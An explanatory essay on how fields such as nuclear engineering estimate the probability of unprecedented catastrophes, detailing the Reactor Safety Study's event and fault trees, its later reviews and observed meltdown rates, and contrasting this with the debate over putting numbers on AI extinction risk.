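# How Academic Fields Put Numbers on Unprecedented Catastrophes, and Why Machine Learning Mostly Does Not

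## What does it mean to put a number on an unprecedented catastrophe?

Several fields of science and engineering publish probabilities or ranges for disasters that nobody has recorded. Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's fuel will melt. Seismologists and volcanologists estimate how often an earthquake or eruption will exceed any in written history, and climate scientists publish ranges for levels of warming that no human society has lived through. An event is unprecedented here if it is absent from the observations available to the people estimating its probability. Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind current artificial intelligence (AI), has no comparable practice, although some of its best-known researchers think AI could cause a global catastrophe.

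The dispute over whether an unprecedented catastrophe can have a probability is older than AI. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of certain matters that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever", a line that Developing Economics' *Brexit's Keynesian Lesson* applies to the 2016 referendum. People still make the same objection when somebody publishes a probability of nuclear war. Marginal Revolution's *Allegedly Unique Events* (2019), a blog post answering them, asks whether they think nuclear war was no likelier during the Cuban Missile Crisis than just afterwards, when Washington and Moscow had a hotline and a test ban treaty. Anyone who agrees that it was likelier during the crisis accepts that the probability of a unique event can be higher or lower. That still leaves open how precisely anyone can measure the probability and what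 a government may do with the result.

### The case against numbers for AI

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that a forecaster must give doubters a reason to accept a probability. They know of only three ways to do this: from past cases, from theory, or by personal judgement. They argue that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

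Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and can narrow the group by age or type of car. Such a group is a reference class, the past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to an event to estimate how often it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that choosing one always takes judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might shift the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the two largest unknowns, which are whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of it.

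Theory can supply a probability without past cases. A poker player who knows the deck can work out the odds of a hand that nobody at the table has ever seen. But the available theories of AI progress rest on loose assumptions. Several forecasts, for instance, are based on the assumption that a machine with human-level abilities would need about as many computations as a human brain, and the brain's number is itself a guess. Even a correct number would not show whether people could control such a machine. Among threats to humanity's survival, Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception only for asteroid impact, where physics and a count of small impacts together give a rate for large ones. They say this is possible because it is a "purely physical system".

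That leaves personal judgement, where forecasters don't show their reasoning and ask to be trusted because of their track record. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about the risk of extinction. At the end, the 75th-percentile estimate of the risk from AI among AI experts and the 25th-percentile estimate among "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-range questions) still differed at least a hundredfold. A good record on elections is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that ordinary scoring would not reveal a forecaster who habitually overestimates the probability of very rare events.

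Another of their arguments applies well beyond AI, including to reactors and asteroids. Even a forecaster with a good model must allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and that chance can't be calculated from the model itself. If this problem invalidated an estimate, it would invalidate estimates in every field, so it must be a matter of degree, depending on how much of the final number comes from a tested model and how much from a guess about the model's failings.

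Narayanan and Kapoor object to using forecasts of extinction in public policy, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a better justification than a guess. They do not say that unique events can never have probabilities. They have no objection to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, think it may help companies, and allow that better evidence could in theory change their minds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they repeat that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and recommend policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their key assumptions proved false.

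So a well-founded probability for a reactor meltdown would refute the blanket claim about unique events and test their account of why AI is different, but it would not refute them.

Doing without a number does not settle the policy question either, because people who are similarly uncertain about the risk can arrive at opposite defaults. An article in Lawfare points out that full quantification is difficult in other regulated areas of risk too. It draws on a widely held view among scholars of regulation that when a technology brings a nontrivial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, policymakers may choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI.

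### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who discloses that she worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, gave a direct answer in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Her main point is that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they want policies compatible with "a range of possible estimates". Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Readers have to guess what probability a word like "negligible" stands for, and their guesses vary widely.

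Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Both agree that an AI-enabled cyberattack that cut off power across the United States for a day would alarm them. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worried person already gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the size of each change shows where the two really differ.

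The example also supports her in a way she does not mention, because the sceptic's figures contradict one another. A 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it gives one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's starting figure. Nobody could have found that mistake if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely" and "somewhat more concerned".

Her evidence that such numbers can be accurate comes from the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade before 2023. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% by February 11, while news outlets were still publishing confident predictions both that Russia would invade and that it would not. The invasion came on February 24. The forecasters did well, but Russia had invaded neighbours before, and they learned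 within weeks whether they were right. An extinction forecast has neither advantage. The same limit applies to a finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, cited by Marginal Revolution. He gathered hundreds of events that clever people had called unique and found that the best forecasters were fairly well calibrated across them. Questions in the tournaments behind that work included who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012.

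Hickman therefore makes a strong case for communicating in numbers, because they make it possible to show that someone is wrong. She does not really try to supply the grounding that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. She says that the exact spread of extinction forecasts matters less than what the exercise reveals about warning signs and scenarios to avoid. They disagree about how much support a number needs before a government acts on it. Hickman argues that a rich set of speculative arguments about a large risk can be more useful to a policymaker than a solid estimate of a tiny one. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the speculative arguments as grounds for restricting anybody.

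### Frequencies and beliefs

Some of the disagreement arises because "probability" has two meanings. It can mean an annual frequency, which is the average number of times an event should happen per year. It can also mean a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is that a statement is true, even a statement about something that can happen only once.

Analysts often convert a frequency into a degree of belief. For example, if the meltdown frequency is one in 20,000 per reactor per year, a fleet of 100 reactors has a frequency of one in 200 per year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one meltdown is about 14%, assuming the rate holds steady and the reactors fail independently. That 14% is a degree of belief about a single period of history. When nobody has yet seen a meltdown, trust in the frequency also depends on confidence in the model that produced it.

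A second distinction is between two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the process. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the difference, although he uses the example for another purpose. It compares a coin known to be fair with a coin suspected of being biased toward an unknown side. Before any tosses, the estimated chance of heads is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%, because all the uncertainty about it was aleatory. The estimate for the suspect coin rises steeply, because much of the uncertainty about it was epistemic and the tosses have removed some of it.

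Two identical probabilities can therefore shift by very different amounts when new evidence arrives. Alexander does not consider this a defect, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him on the principle, but they object that policymakers who ask this about AI will not get a satisfactory answer.

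### Three kinds of unprecedented event

The word "unprecedented" covers situations that differ a good deal in how much evidence an analyst can find.

Sometimes the whole event has never happened but its parts have. The standard example is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. American commercial reactors of the relevant types had by then run for some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel. That record alone is weak evidence of safety, because even if the true rate had been one meltdown in every 67 reactor-years, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 200. Rasmussen's team nevertheless estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and put the uncertainty on its accident probabilities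 at roughly a factor of five in either direction. Pumps, pipes and valves fail fairly often, and operators and maintenance crews make mistakes, so the team could combine the rates of these smaller failures to estimate a meltdown rate far lower than the record alone could support.

Other catastrophes have happened, but before anyone could record them. The Yellowstone supervolcano has had eruptions large enough to form a caldera, the basin left when the ground collapses into an emptied magma chamber, and geologists can study what those eruptions left behind. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, puts the chance of another at about one in 14,000 over the next 50 years, or one in 700,000 per year. This estimate covers only the eruption. How many people would survive depends on how societies respond, which geologists can't learn from the rocks.

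Extinction caused by AI so far belongs to neither group. It has left no traces in the ground, and nobody has broken it down into steps that each have an agreed failure rate. titotal rejects extrapolating from deaths that AI has already caused, because there are too few to fix a trend and the trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people worry about. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues more bluntly that any estimate should start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero. That cannot be right as it stands, because a forecaster who starts from a probability of exactly zero can never move off it, whatever the evidence. The base rate of meltdowns in American commercial reactors was also zero in 1975. A long run without a catastrophe justifies a low starting point, and how low depends on how long the run is and how much the world has changed since.

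Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids because the system is purely physical. This sorting also casts doubt on that reason, since a nuclear power station is not purely physical, yet Rasmussen's team estimated how often operators and maintenance crews would make errors. It seems to matter more whether the parts of an event have a record of their own, or whether the event has left traces that somebody can count. Human behaviour makes both harder to find but doesn't rule them out. On that reading, AI's position could change if researchers found steps on the way to a catastrophe that they could measure separately.

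### What would count as a counterexample

Anyone who says that other sciences "routinely" quantify unprecedented disasters should be able to point to a published number, a stated method that an outsider can check, and a decision that the number informed. The early history of reactor risk shows why each matters. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts several attempts to quantify that risk, most of which don't meet all three requirements.

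In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated American nuclear power, publicly estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at about one in a million per reactor per year. The estimate accompanied a study that Congress had requested for a law on nuclear accident indemnity. The commission arrived at the number by polling experts, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

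In the mid-1960s the commission sought better numbers. One contractor, working from very limited operating data, could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate combined judgement with failure data and put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The two results differed by a factor of at least 200,000, far more than the hundredfold difference that Narayanan and Kapoor cite in criticizing AI forecasters. Regulatory staff judged the second set of estimates useless, and the commission did not publish the results.

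Rasmussen's 1975 study had a public number and a method that critics could examine in detail. They soon attacked its calculations, its incomplete data and its comparisons with other risks, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected it. The study later became a founding document of risk-informed regulation, in which such estimates help regulators decide what to require. It therefore passes all three tests, though it passed the last only after some years. The wild disagreement of the 1960s was not permanent, which is some encouragement for anyone attempting similar estimates for AI, although reactor engineers had a growing record of component failures to work from.

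A number can pass the tests and still be wrong, even if the method behind it is fully explicit. titotal gives an example from terrorism. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, meaning that attacks become rarer by a fixed factor each time the toll is multiplied by ten. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack over the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten and the extrapolation runs for another seven, so a slight downward bend in the line would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller. The slope had also changed considerably within the 50 years of data. The estimate rests on more past cases than Rasmussen had reactor-years, but it is still worth very little because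 nobody has shown that the causes of ordinary attacks also determine the chance of one that could kill everybody.

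## How do nuclear engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown?

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by breaking it down into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. In this method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an analyst lists the sequences of failures that could end in an accident, estimates the probability of each step and combines the probabilities. The first full application to commercial reactors was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, usually called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen's team of 60 spent three years, 70 man-years of work and about four million dollars on it. They studied two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and applied the results to the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980.

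The two plants represented the two main American designs. In a pressurized water reactor such as Surry, the water around the fuel stays liquid under high pressure and heats a separate steam circuit. In a boiling water reactor such as Peach Bottom, the water boils inside the reactor vessel. Both kinds need cooling even after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, at first a few percent of normal output. If nothing carries that heat away, the fuel eventually reaches about 5,000°F and melts. Rasmussen's team therefore had to work out how often the cooling would fail.

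### From a first failure to a melted core

The team started with initiating events, the faults or disturbances that a plant's safety systems must handle. Some are loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe, pump or valve breaks and the cooling water escapes. Others are transients, which are any events that require the reactor to shut down, such as a failure of the power lines that feed the plant. Transients happened about ten times a year at a typical reactor, so the team could take their frequency directly from operating records. The team had to estimate the frequency of breaks in the largest pipes from general data about pipe failures, and arrived at one break per 10,000 reactor-years.

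An event tree shows what could follow an event such as a large pipe break. The outcome depends on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building works, and whether the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) holds. Each of the four can succeed or fail, which gives 16 paths through the tree. About half are impossible because the other systems can't operate without electricity. The analyst deletes these and multiplies the probabilities along each remaining path. A system's probability of failure can differ between paths, since an earlier failure may have damaged it or cut off its power.

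One of the real accident sequences for Surry shows the arithmetic. Reactors lost outside power about 0.2 times a year. The team put the chance that the backup water supply for removing heat would then fail at 1.5 in 10,000, and the chance that nobody would restore outside power within about an hour at 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.00015 by 0.2 gives 0.000006, or about one meltdown in 170,000 reactor-years. Both figures of 0.2 came from experience with power failures, but the 1.5 in 10,000 did not, because no plant had run long enough for anyone to observe so rare a failure.

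### Fault trees and failure rates

The team used fault trees to get numbers like that one. A fault tree runs in the opposite direction to an event tree: it begins with the failure of a whole system and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. In a short history for the commission, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, Bartel (2016) traces the technique to the aerospace industry and mentions its use in developing the Minuteman missile.

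Rasmussen's team illustrated the fault tree with the power supply to a reactor's safety systems. These systems need alternating current to run and direct current for their controls. Losing either one disables them, so the analyst adds the two probabilities. If each is one in 1,000, the total is about two in 1,000. The plant loses its alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. The tree continues downward until it reaches parts, such as pumps and valves, that have failed often enough to provide statistics.

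American reactors had too little operating history to provide most of those statistics. The team borrowed failure rates for similar components working under similar conditions in fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants, and asked reliability specialists how much to raise the rates for radiation and hot steam. Borrowing these rates meant choosing a reference class, but this choice is easier to defend than those in the AI debate because a pump in a coal-fired station does much the same job as a pump in a reactor.

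The borrowed rates were still rough. For most components, the top of the plausible range was 10 or 100 times the bottom, and for a few it was 1,000 times. The team used a Monte Carlo calculation to find out how much this affected the result for the whole system. A computer drew a random value for each component from its range, calculated the system's failure probability, and repeated this with new draws. The spread of the results showed how uncertain that probability was.

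The trees also covered mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, which in many cases contributed more than equipment failures did. After a large pipe break at Surry, for example, the emergency cooling system first injects fresh water, and the operators must then realign it to recirculate water. The team's estimate of the chance of failure at that stage depended largely on how likely the operators were to make a mistake in the realignment.

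The team reported that its calculated probabilities closely matched the record for systems that had failed often enough to allow a comparison. This supports the method, but it tests only individual systems and doesn't show whether the team combined their probabilities correctly or missed a sequence of failures.

Some of the results surprised engineers who had concentrated on the largest possible pipe break. At Surry, breaks between half an inch and two inches across accounted for about two meltdowns per 100,000 reactor-years, roughly seven times as many as large breaks. The small breaks were ten times as frequent, and the emergency pumps that dealt with them were not much more reliable than those for large breaks.

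The team also found a weakness in a pair of valves that separated Surry's high-pressure water from a low-pressure cooling system. One valve could fail open without anyone noticing. If the other then ruptured, water at 2,250 pounds per square inch would enter pipes designed for 600, and radioactivity could escape through the break, bypassing the containment. The team estimated the chance of this at four in a million per year and calculated that testing each valve monthly would make it about 20 times less likely. A plant's owner could act on this finding without trusting the estimate for all meltdowns, because the finding depends only on how two valves work.

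The sum over all the important sequences came to about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

### From melted fuel to deaths outside the plant

A meltdown may not kill anybody, so the team continued the calculation beyond the reactor. It identified about 1,000 sequences of events that would melt the core. Because many involved similar physical processes, the team reduced them, for the pressurized water reactor, to 38 cases and then to nine categories of radioactive release. The worst category included a steam explosion, in which molten fuel falls into water and the blast breaks open both the reactor vessel and the containment. In the mildest meltdowns, the fuel melts through the floor and the soil traps much of the radioactivity.

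The harm from a release depends on the wind and on who lives downwind. The team took 90 weather samples from a year of hourly records at six typical sites and used census data to count the people in 16 directions around the planned and existing plants. It also modeled evacuation, based on evacuations in other emergencies. In all, it calculated the health effects for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

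The team estimated that the most likely meltdown would cause less than one death. It put the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people at one in three million per reactor per year, and of one that killed 1,000 or more at one in 100 million. The largest toll it reported was 3,300, with a probability of about one in a billion. These figures count only deaths within about a year. For its charts of deaths and property damage, the team put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities and a factor of four for the number of deaths. Its summary gave the chance of a meltdown as one in 20,000 per reactor per year, without a range.

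The team left sabotage out of its calculations because it could find no convincing way to estimate the probability of an attack. It also conceded that nobody could prove that the trees included every important accident sequence, though it thought a major omission unlikely.

### What the trees add to the operating record

The 200 reactor-years without a meltdown could rule out only rates above about one in 67, or 1.5% per reactor per year. That limit comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If something has not happened in a given number of trials, its rate is below three divided by that number, with 95% confidence. The team's estimate of one in 20,000 is about 300 times lower than that limit, and the whole of that difference rests on the trees.

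The difference comes from multiplying small probabilities, and simple multiplication is correct only when the failures are independent. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and that the plant has two backup cooling trains (separate sets of pumps and valves), either of which can save the core. Each train fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years.

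Now suppose that a tenth of each train's failures are common-cause failures, in which one cause disables both trains at once. For example, the same technician may have misadjusted both pumps, or both may have come from the same faulty batch. Shared causes then disable both trains one time in 1,000, and separate failures add a little less than one in 10,000. The total chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to 0.00108, so a meltdown is about eleven times as likely, or roughly once in 925,000 years. Each train still fails one time in 100, so testing one train on its own would not reveal the difference.

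Adding a third train would reduce the frequency of meltdowns by only about 7% if the shared cause disables all three trains, compared with making them 100 times rarer if the trains failed independently.

Rasmussen's team called the problem the most uncertain area of the study, and noted that earlier calculations for engineered systems had often given failure rates too low to be consistent with experience. Drawing the trees made some dependencies easy to see. Surry shared one of its diesel generators between two reactors, and the generator could serve only one of them if the grid failed. The backup water supply therefore had a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of failing when the grid was down, compared with 0.4 in 10,000 when it was up.

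The team used judgement to estimate other dependencies. For an earthquake of the size that the plants were built to withstand, it put the chance of damage to any one safety system at one in 1,000. A meltdown generally required two systems to fail. The chance of both failing was one in a million if the failures were independent, and one in 1,000 if one always accompanied the other. Lacking better information, the team made a reasonable guess of about three in 100,000, midway between these values on a logarithmic scale, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 either way. It concluded that earthquakes added little to the total risk.

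In March 1975, before the team had finished, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Bartel recounts that it burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators had to make emergency repairs to shut the reactor down safely. The team had already judged that large fires were unlikely to matter much. From this fire, it calculated that such fires might cause about one meltdown per 100,000 reactor-years, or 20% of the rate from all other causes combined. It kept its original judgement, reasoning that the addition fell within the uncertainty of its other estimates.

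### The Lewis review

In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall told the commission that many people believed the study had created a misleading impression of certainty. The commission appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues considered the combination of event trees and fault trees sound, called it the best available tool where the data were adequate, and urged the commission to use it more widely and sooner.

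The reviewers could not tell, however, whether the team's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, because they had no way to weigh its likely errors against each other. The team had adopted regulators' cautious assumptions and ignored operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, which probably made the estimate too high. But it had probably also underestimated the risk from common-cause failures, and it might have missed some accident sequences. The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures, and statistical methods that were wrong in places. They also did not accept that fires and earthquakes contributed almost nothing to the risk.

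One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further in a footnote. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the probability of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. His doubt applies to the factor of 300. The other six reviewers did not share this doubt in general, but their finding on the error bounds gives it some support.

The reviewers' most damaging criticism was of the executive summary, the only part that most politicians and journalists read. The summary stated that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was, and its charts compared reactors with plane crashes, fires and dam failures. The charts counted only early deaths, but a table elsewhere in the summary showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million annual chance could cause 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Lewis and colleagues said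 that the summary did not adequately show the full consequences of an accident or how uncertain the probabilities were. They also found the main report so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it.

Soon afterwards, Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, but was certain he had greatly understated the uncertainty. Lewis believed that Rasmussen agreed.

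In January 1979 the commission accepted the findings. In a statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. In 1975 it had called the same study "a soundly based and impressive work". The commission still supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Its accompanying instructions allowed staff to use the estimates to compare alternative designs and the method to rank accident sequences, provided that they took account of the criticisms. Staff could not make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any regulatory decision.

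Estimates of meltdown risk can be more reliable for comparing two designs than for giving the total risk of either one. If the assumed failure rate for a type of valve is three times too high, the estimates for two designs that both depend on it may be wrong by similar amounts, so their ranking can be correct even though both totals are wrong. But a comparison can still mislead if one design has a weakness that the analysis omits.

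### The industry's reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, disagreed with part of the review. Its analysts argued that the 1975 estimate was most likely 12 times too high and could be at most four times too low. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, repeated the limit of four and cited an EPRI conclusion that the error bounds, "although perhaps understated", were not necessarily "greatly understated".

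That conclusion is hard to reconcile with EPRI's own figures, in which the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The two are compatible only if "understated" refers mainly to the top of the range. If the central estimate falls by a factor of 12 while the range widens by a factor of 13, the top stays roughly where it was and nearly all the extra uncertainty is toward lower risk. EPRI's dispute with Lewis was therefore mostly about whether the original estimate was too high or too low, and Lewis's group had said it could not tell.

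The 1981 paper supported its limit with the record of commercial reactors around the world and of the US Navy's reactors. More experience narrows the range, but slowly. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate four times the study's with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. Licensed American commercial reactors had accumulated about 440 by February 1979, according to *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie*. A limit of four times the study's rate must therefore have depended heavily on the foreign and naval reactors, on the study's own calculations, or on a confidence level below 95%.

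### The five-plant study and later regulation

The commission's withdrawal discouraged its staff from using PRA, but only briefly. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor gradually lost its cooling water. Rasmussen's team had pointed out that such small losses of coolant were important. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, writes in *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA* that official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the commission's chairman considered it important to licensing reviews and new designs. Wellock adds that PRA was easier to use well once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

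Researchers meanwhile developed separate methods for fires, earthquakes and human error to address the gaps that Lewis's group had identified, and began to study plants that were not running at full power. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission brought much of this work together in NUREG-1150, *Severe Accident Risks*, which covered five plants instead of two and drew on 15 more years of research and operating data. According to Bartel, the results were similar to those of 1975 but indicated that the plants were somewhat safer.

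The study also changed how analysts used judgement. Where they lacked adequate data, such as on how a containment building would respond to the pressures of a meltdown, they asked panels of specialists for ranges of values with probabilities attached. They then carried these ranges through the rest of the calculation. Rasmussen's team had also relied on judgement, as in its estimate for earthquakes, but it had made many such choices itself and readers had trouble finding them. A formal panel lets outsiders see who disagreed and by how much. It adds no observations, though, so the final range can be only as reliable as the experts' judgement of their own uncertainty.

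Peer review also improved. Lewis's group had criticized the review of the 1975 report as inadequate. In June 1989, before the final version of the later study appeared, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a special committee of American and foreign experts examine the study's methods and conclusions.

In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters as far as the methods and data allowed. It kept the older deterministic rules, which require a plant to withstand a fixed list of accidents, such as the rupture of a major pipe, regardless of how probable each one is. Those rules also require defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that safety does not depend on any single one. Regulators call the combination "risk-informed" because the calculated risk is one consideration among several.

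Under the commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which dates from 1998, a plant owner who wants to change a reactor's licence, for instance to test a pump less often, can support the request with an estimate of how the change would affect the core damage frequency. This is the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage or melt the fuel. In the guide's 2018 revision, an increase of less than one in a million per year counts as very small. The commission will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total is below about one in 10,000, and will not normally consider anything larger. The owner must also show that the plant keeps its defence in depth and adequate safety margins. A companion guide from 2004 explains how to judge whether the PRA is good enough. Many plants also use similar calculations for fire protection under a separate standard.

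These limits go further than the commission would in 1979. Measuring the size of an increase means comparing two versions of the same plant, a kind of use the commission still allowed. The limit of one in 10,000 on the total is an absolute probability, far too low for a single plant's operating record to confirm.

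## Did the meltdown estimates match what happened?

Since Rasmussen's team published its estimate, reactor fuel has melted in three well-known accidents. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a stuck valve. In 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. In 2011, a tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. To compare these accidents with the predicted rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, we need to know how long the world's reactors have run in total.

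*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives a world total of 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world* lists 413 operating reactors at the end of 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed 417 in July 2026. Adding about 415 reactor-years for each year after 2012 brings the total to roughly 20,600 by the end of 2025. For the United States, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) counts 3,731 reactor-years by the end of 2011. The country has had 92 to 104 reactors since then, bringing its total to about 5,100.

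At Rasmussen's rate, we would expect about 0.26 core melts in American reactors by now, and there has been one. Worldwide, we would expect about one, and there have been three accidents involving five reactors. The American figure is the fairer test, because Rasmussen's team studied two American plants and never claimed to describe Soviet or Japanese ones. But even if the rate were exactly right, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one American melt by now.

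### How much three accidents can settle

The standard tool for such small counts is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a particular number of rare, independent events at a known average rate. Analysts can also use it to estimate an unknown rate from the number of events observed. For three observed events, the 95% interval runs from the rate at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which three or fewer would.

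The table applies this to four ways of counting. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to sustain its chain reaction, while American light-water reactors use ordinary water both to sustain the reaction and to cool the fuel. The third row therefore leaves out Chernobyl and is based on the assumption that light-water reactors account for about four-fifths of the world's reactor experience.

| What counts | Reactor-years | Melts expected at one in 20,000 | Melts observed | 95% interval for the true rate |
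|---|---|---|---|---|
| American reactors | 5,100 | 0.26 | 1 | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 |
| All reactors, by accident | 20,600 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Light-water reactors, by accident | 16,500 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 in 68,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| All reactors, by melted core | 20,600 | 1.0 | 5 | 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 1,800 |

Rasmussen's rate lies inside the first three intervals and outside the fourth, but the fourth is too narrow because the Poisson calculation treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent when one tsunami caused them all. The right count is five for estimating how many reactors melt per year of operation and three for estimating how often accidents happen.

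The American count also depends on how a melt is defined. Harold Lewis, who had led the 1978 review, later defined it as "core on the floor" and calculated how the estimated probability of a melt at American reactors changes as years pass without one (Lewis 1988). The fuel at Three Mile Island never escaped the reactor vessel, so by this definition the United States has had no core melts, and the record shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,700.

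When each accident is counted once, the observed meltdown rate in the United States is 3.9 times Rasmussen's estimate, and the worldwide rate is 2.9 times. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) said his estimate could be at most four times too low. Both ratios are within that limit, but their uncertainty intervals extend well beyond it.

### Statistical studies since Fukushima

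Several researchers have tried to estimate the rate from accidents alone. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, where a rate of one in 10,000 would typically have produced one. It also compared the costs simulated in risk assessments with those of 99 real events, which the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool had gathered from archives and press reports. The assessments had underestimated the frequency of events costing more than a billion dollars about a hundredfold, a much larger gap than the one for core damage.

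Rose and Sweeting counted four core melts in 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011, a rate of one per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one in 13,548 to one in 1,442. They treated Fukushima as one accident and included a 1967 accident at a power reactor near Dumfries in Scotland. Raju's list omits Dumfries but includes two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. The two lists agree only on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. They differ partly because the IAEA requires its members to report incidents but makes the reports public for only 12 months.

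In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) wrote that more than one core melt could occur somewhere in the world within the next decade. None did. From 2012 to 2025, the world's reactors ran for about 5,800 reactor-years. At a rate of one melt per 3,700 reactor-years, that would produce an average of 1.6 melts, with about a 21% chance of none. The absence of melts in that period is therefore only weak evidence that the estimate was too high. It is stronger evidence against the top of the interval, where the chance of none was about 2%.

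Raju instead calculated how probable it is that the true rate is as low as manufacturers claim. Areva put the core damage frequency of its EPR reactor at about one in 1.4 million per year, and Westinghouse put that of its AP1000 at about one in two million. Indian officials gave one in ten million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Raju started by treating all accident rates as equally likely, then updated on six core-damage accidents (or eight, counting the Fukushima reactors separately). Even with six accidents, the probability that the true rate was one in ten million or lower was about four in a trillion trillion.

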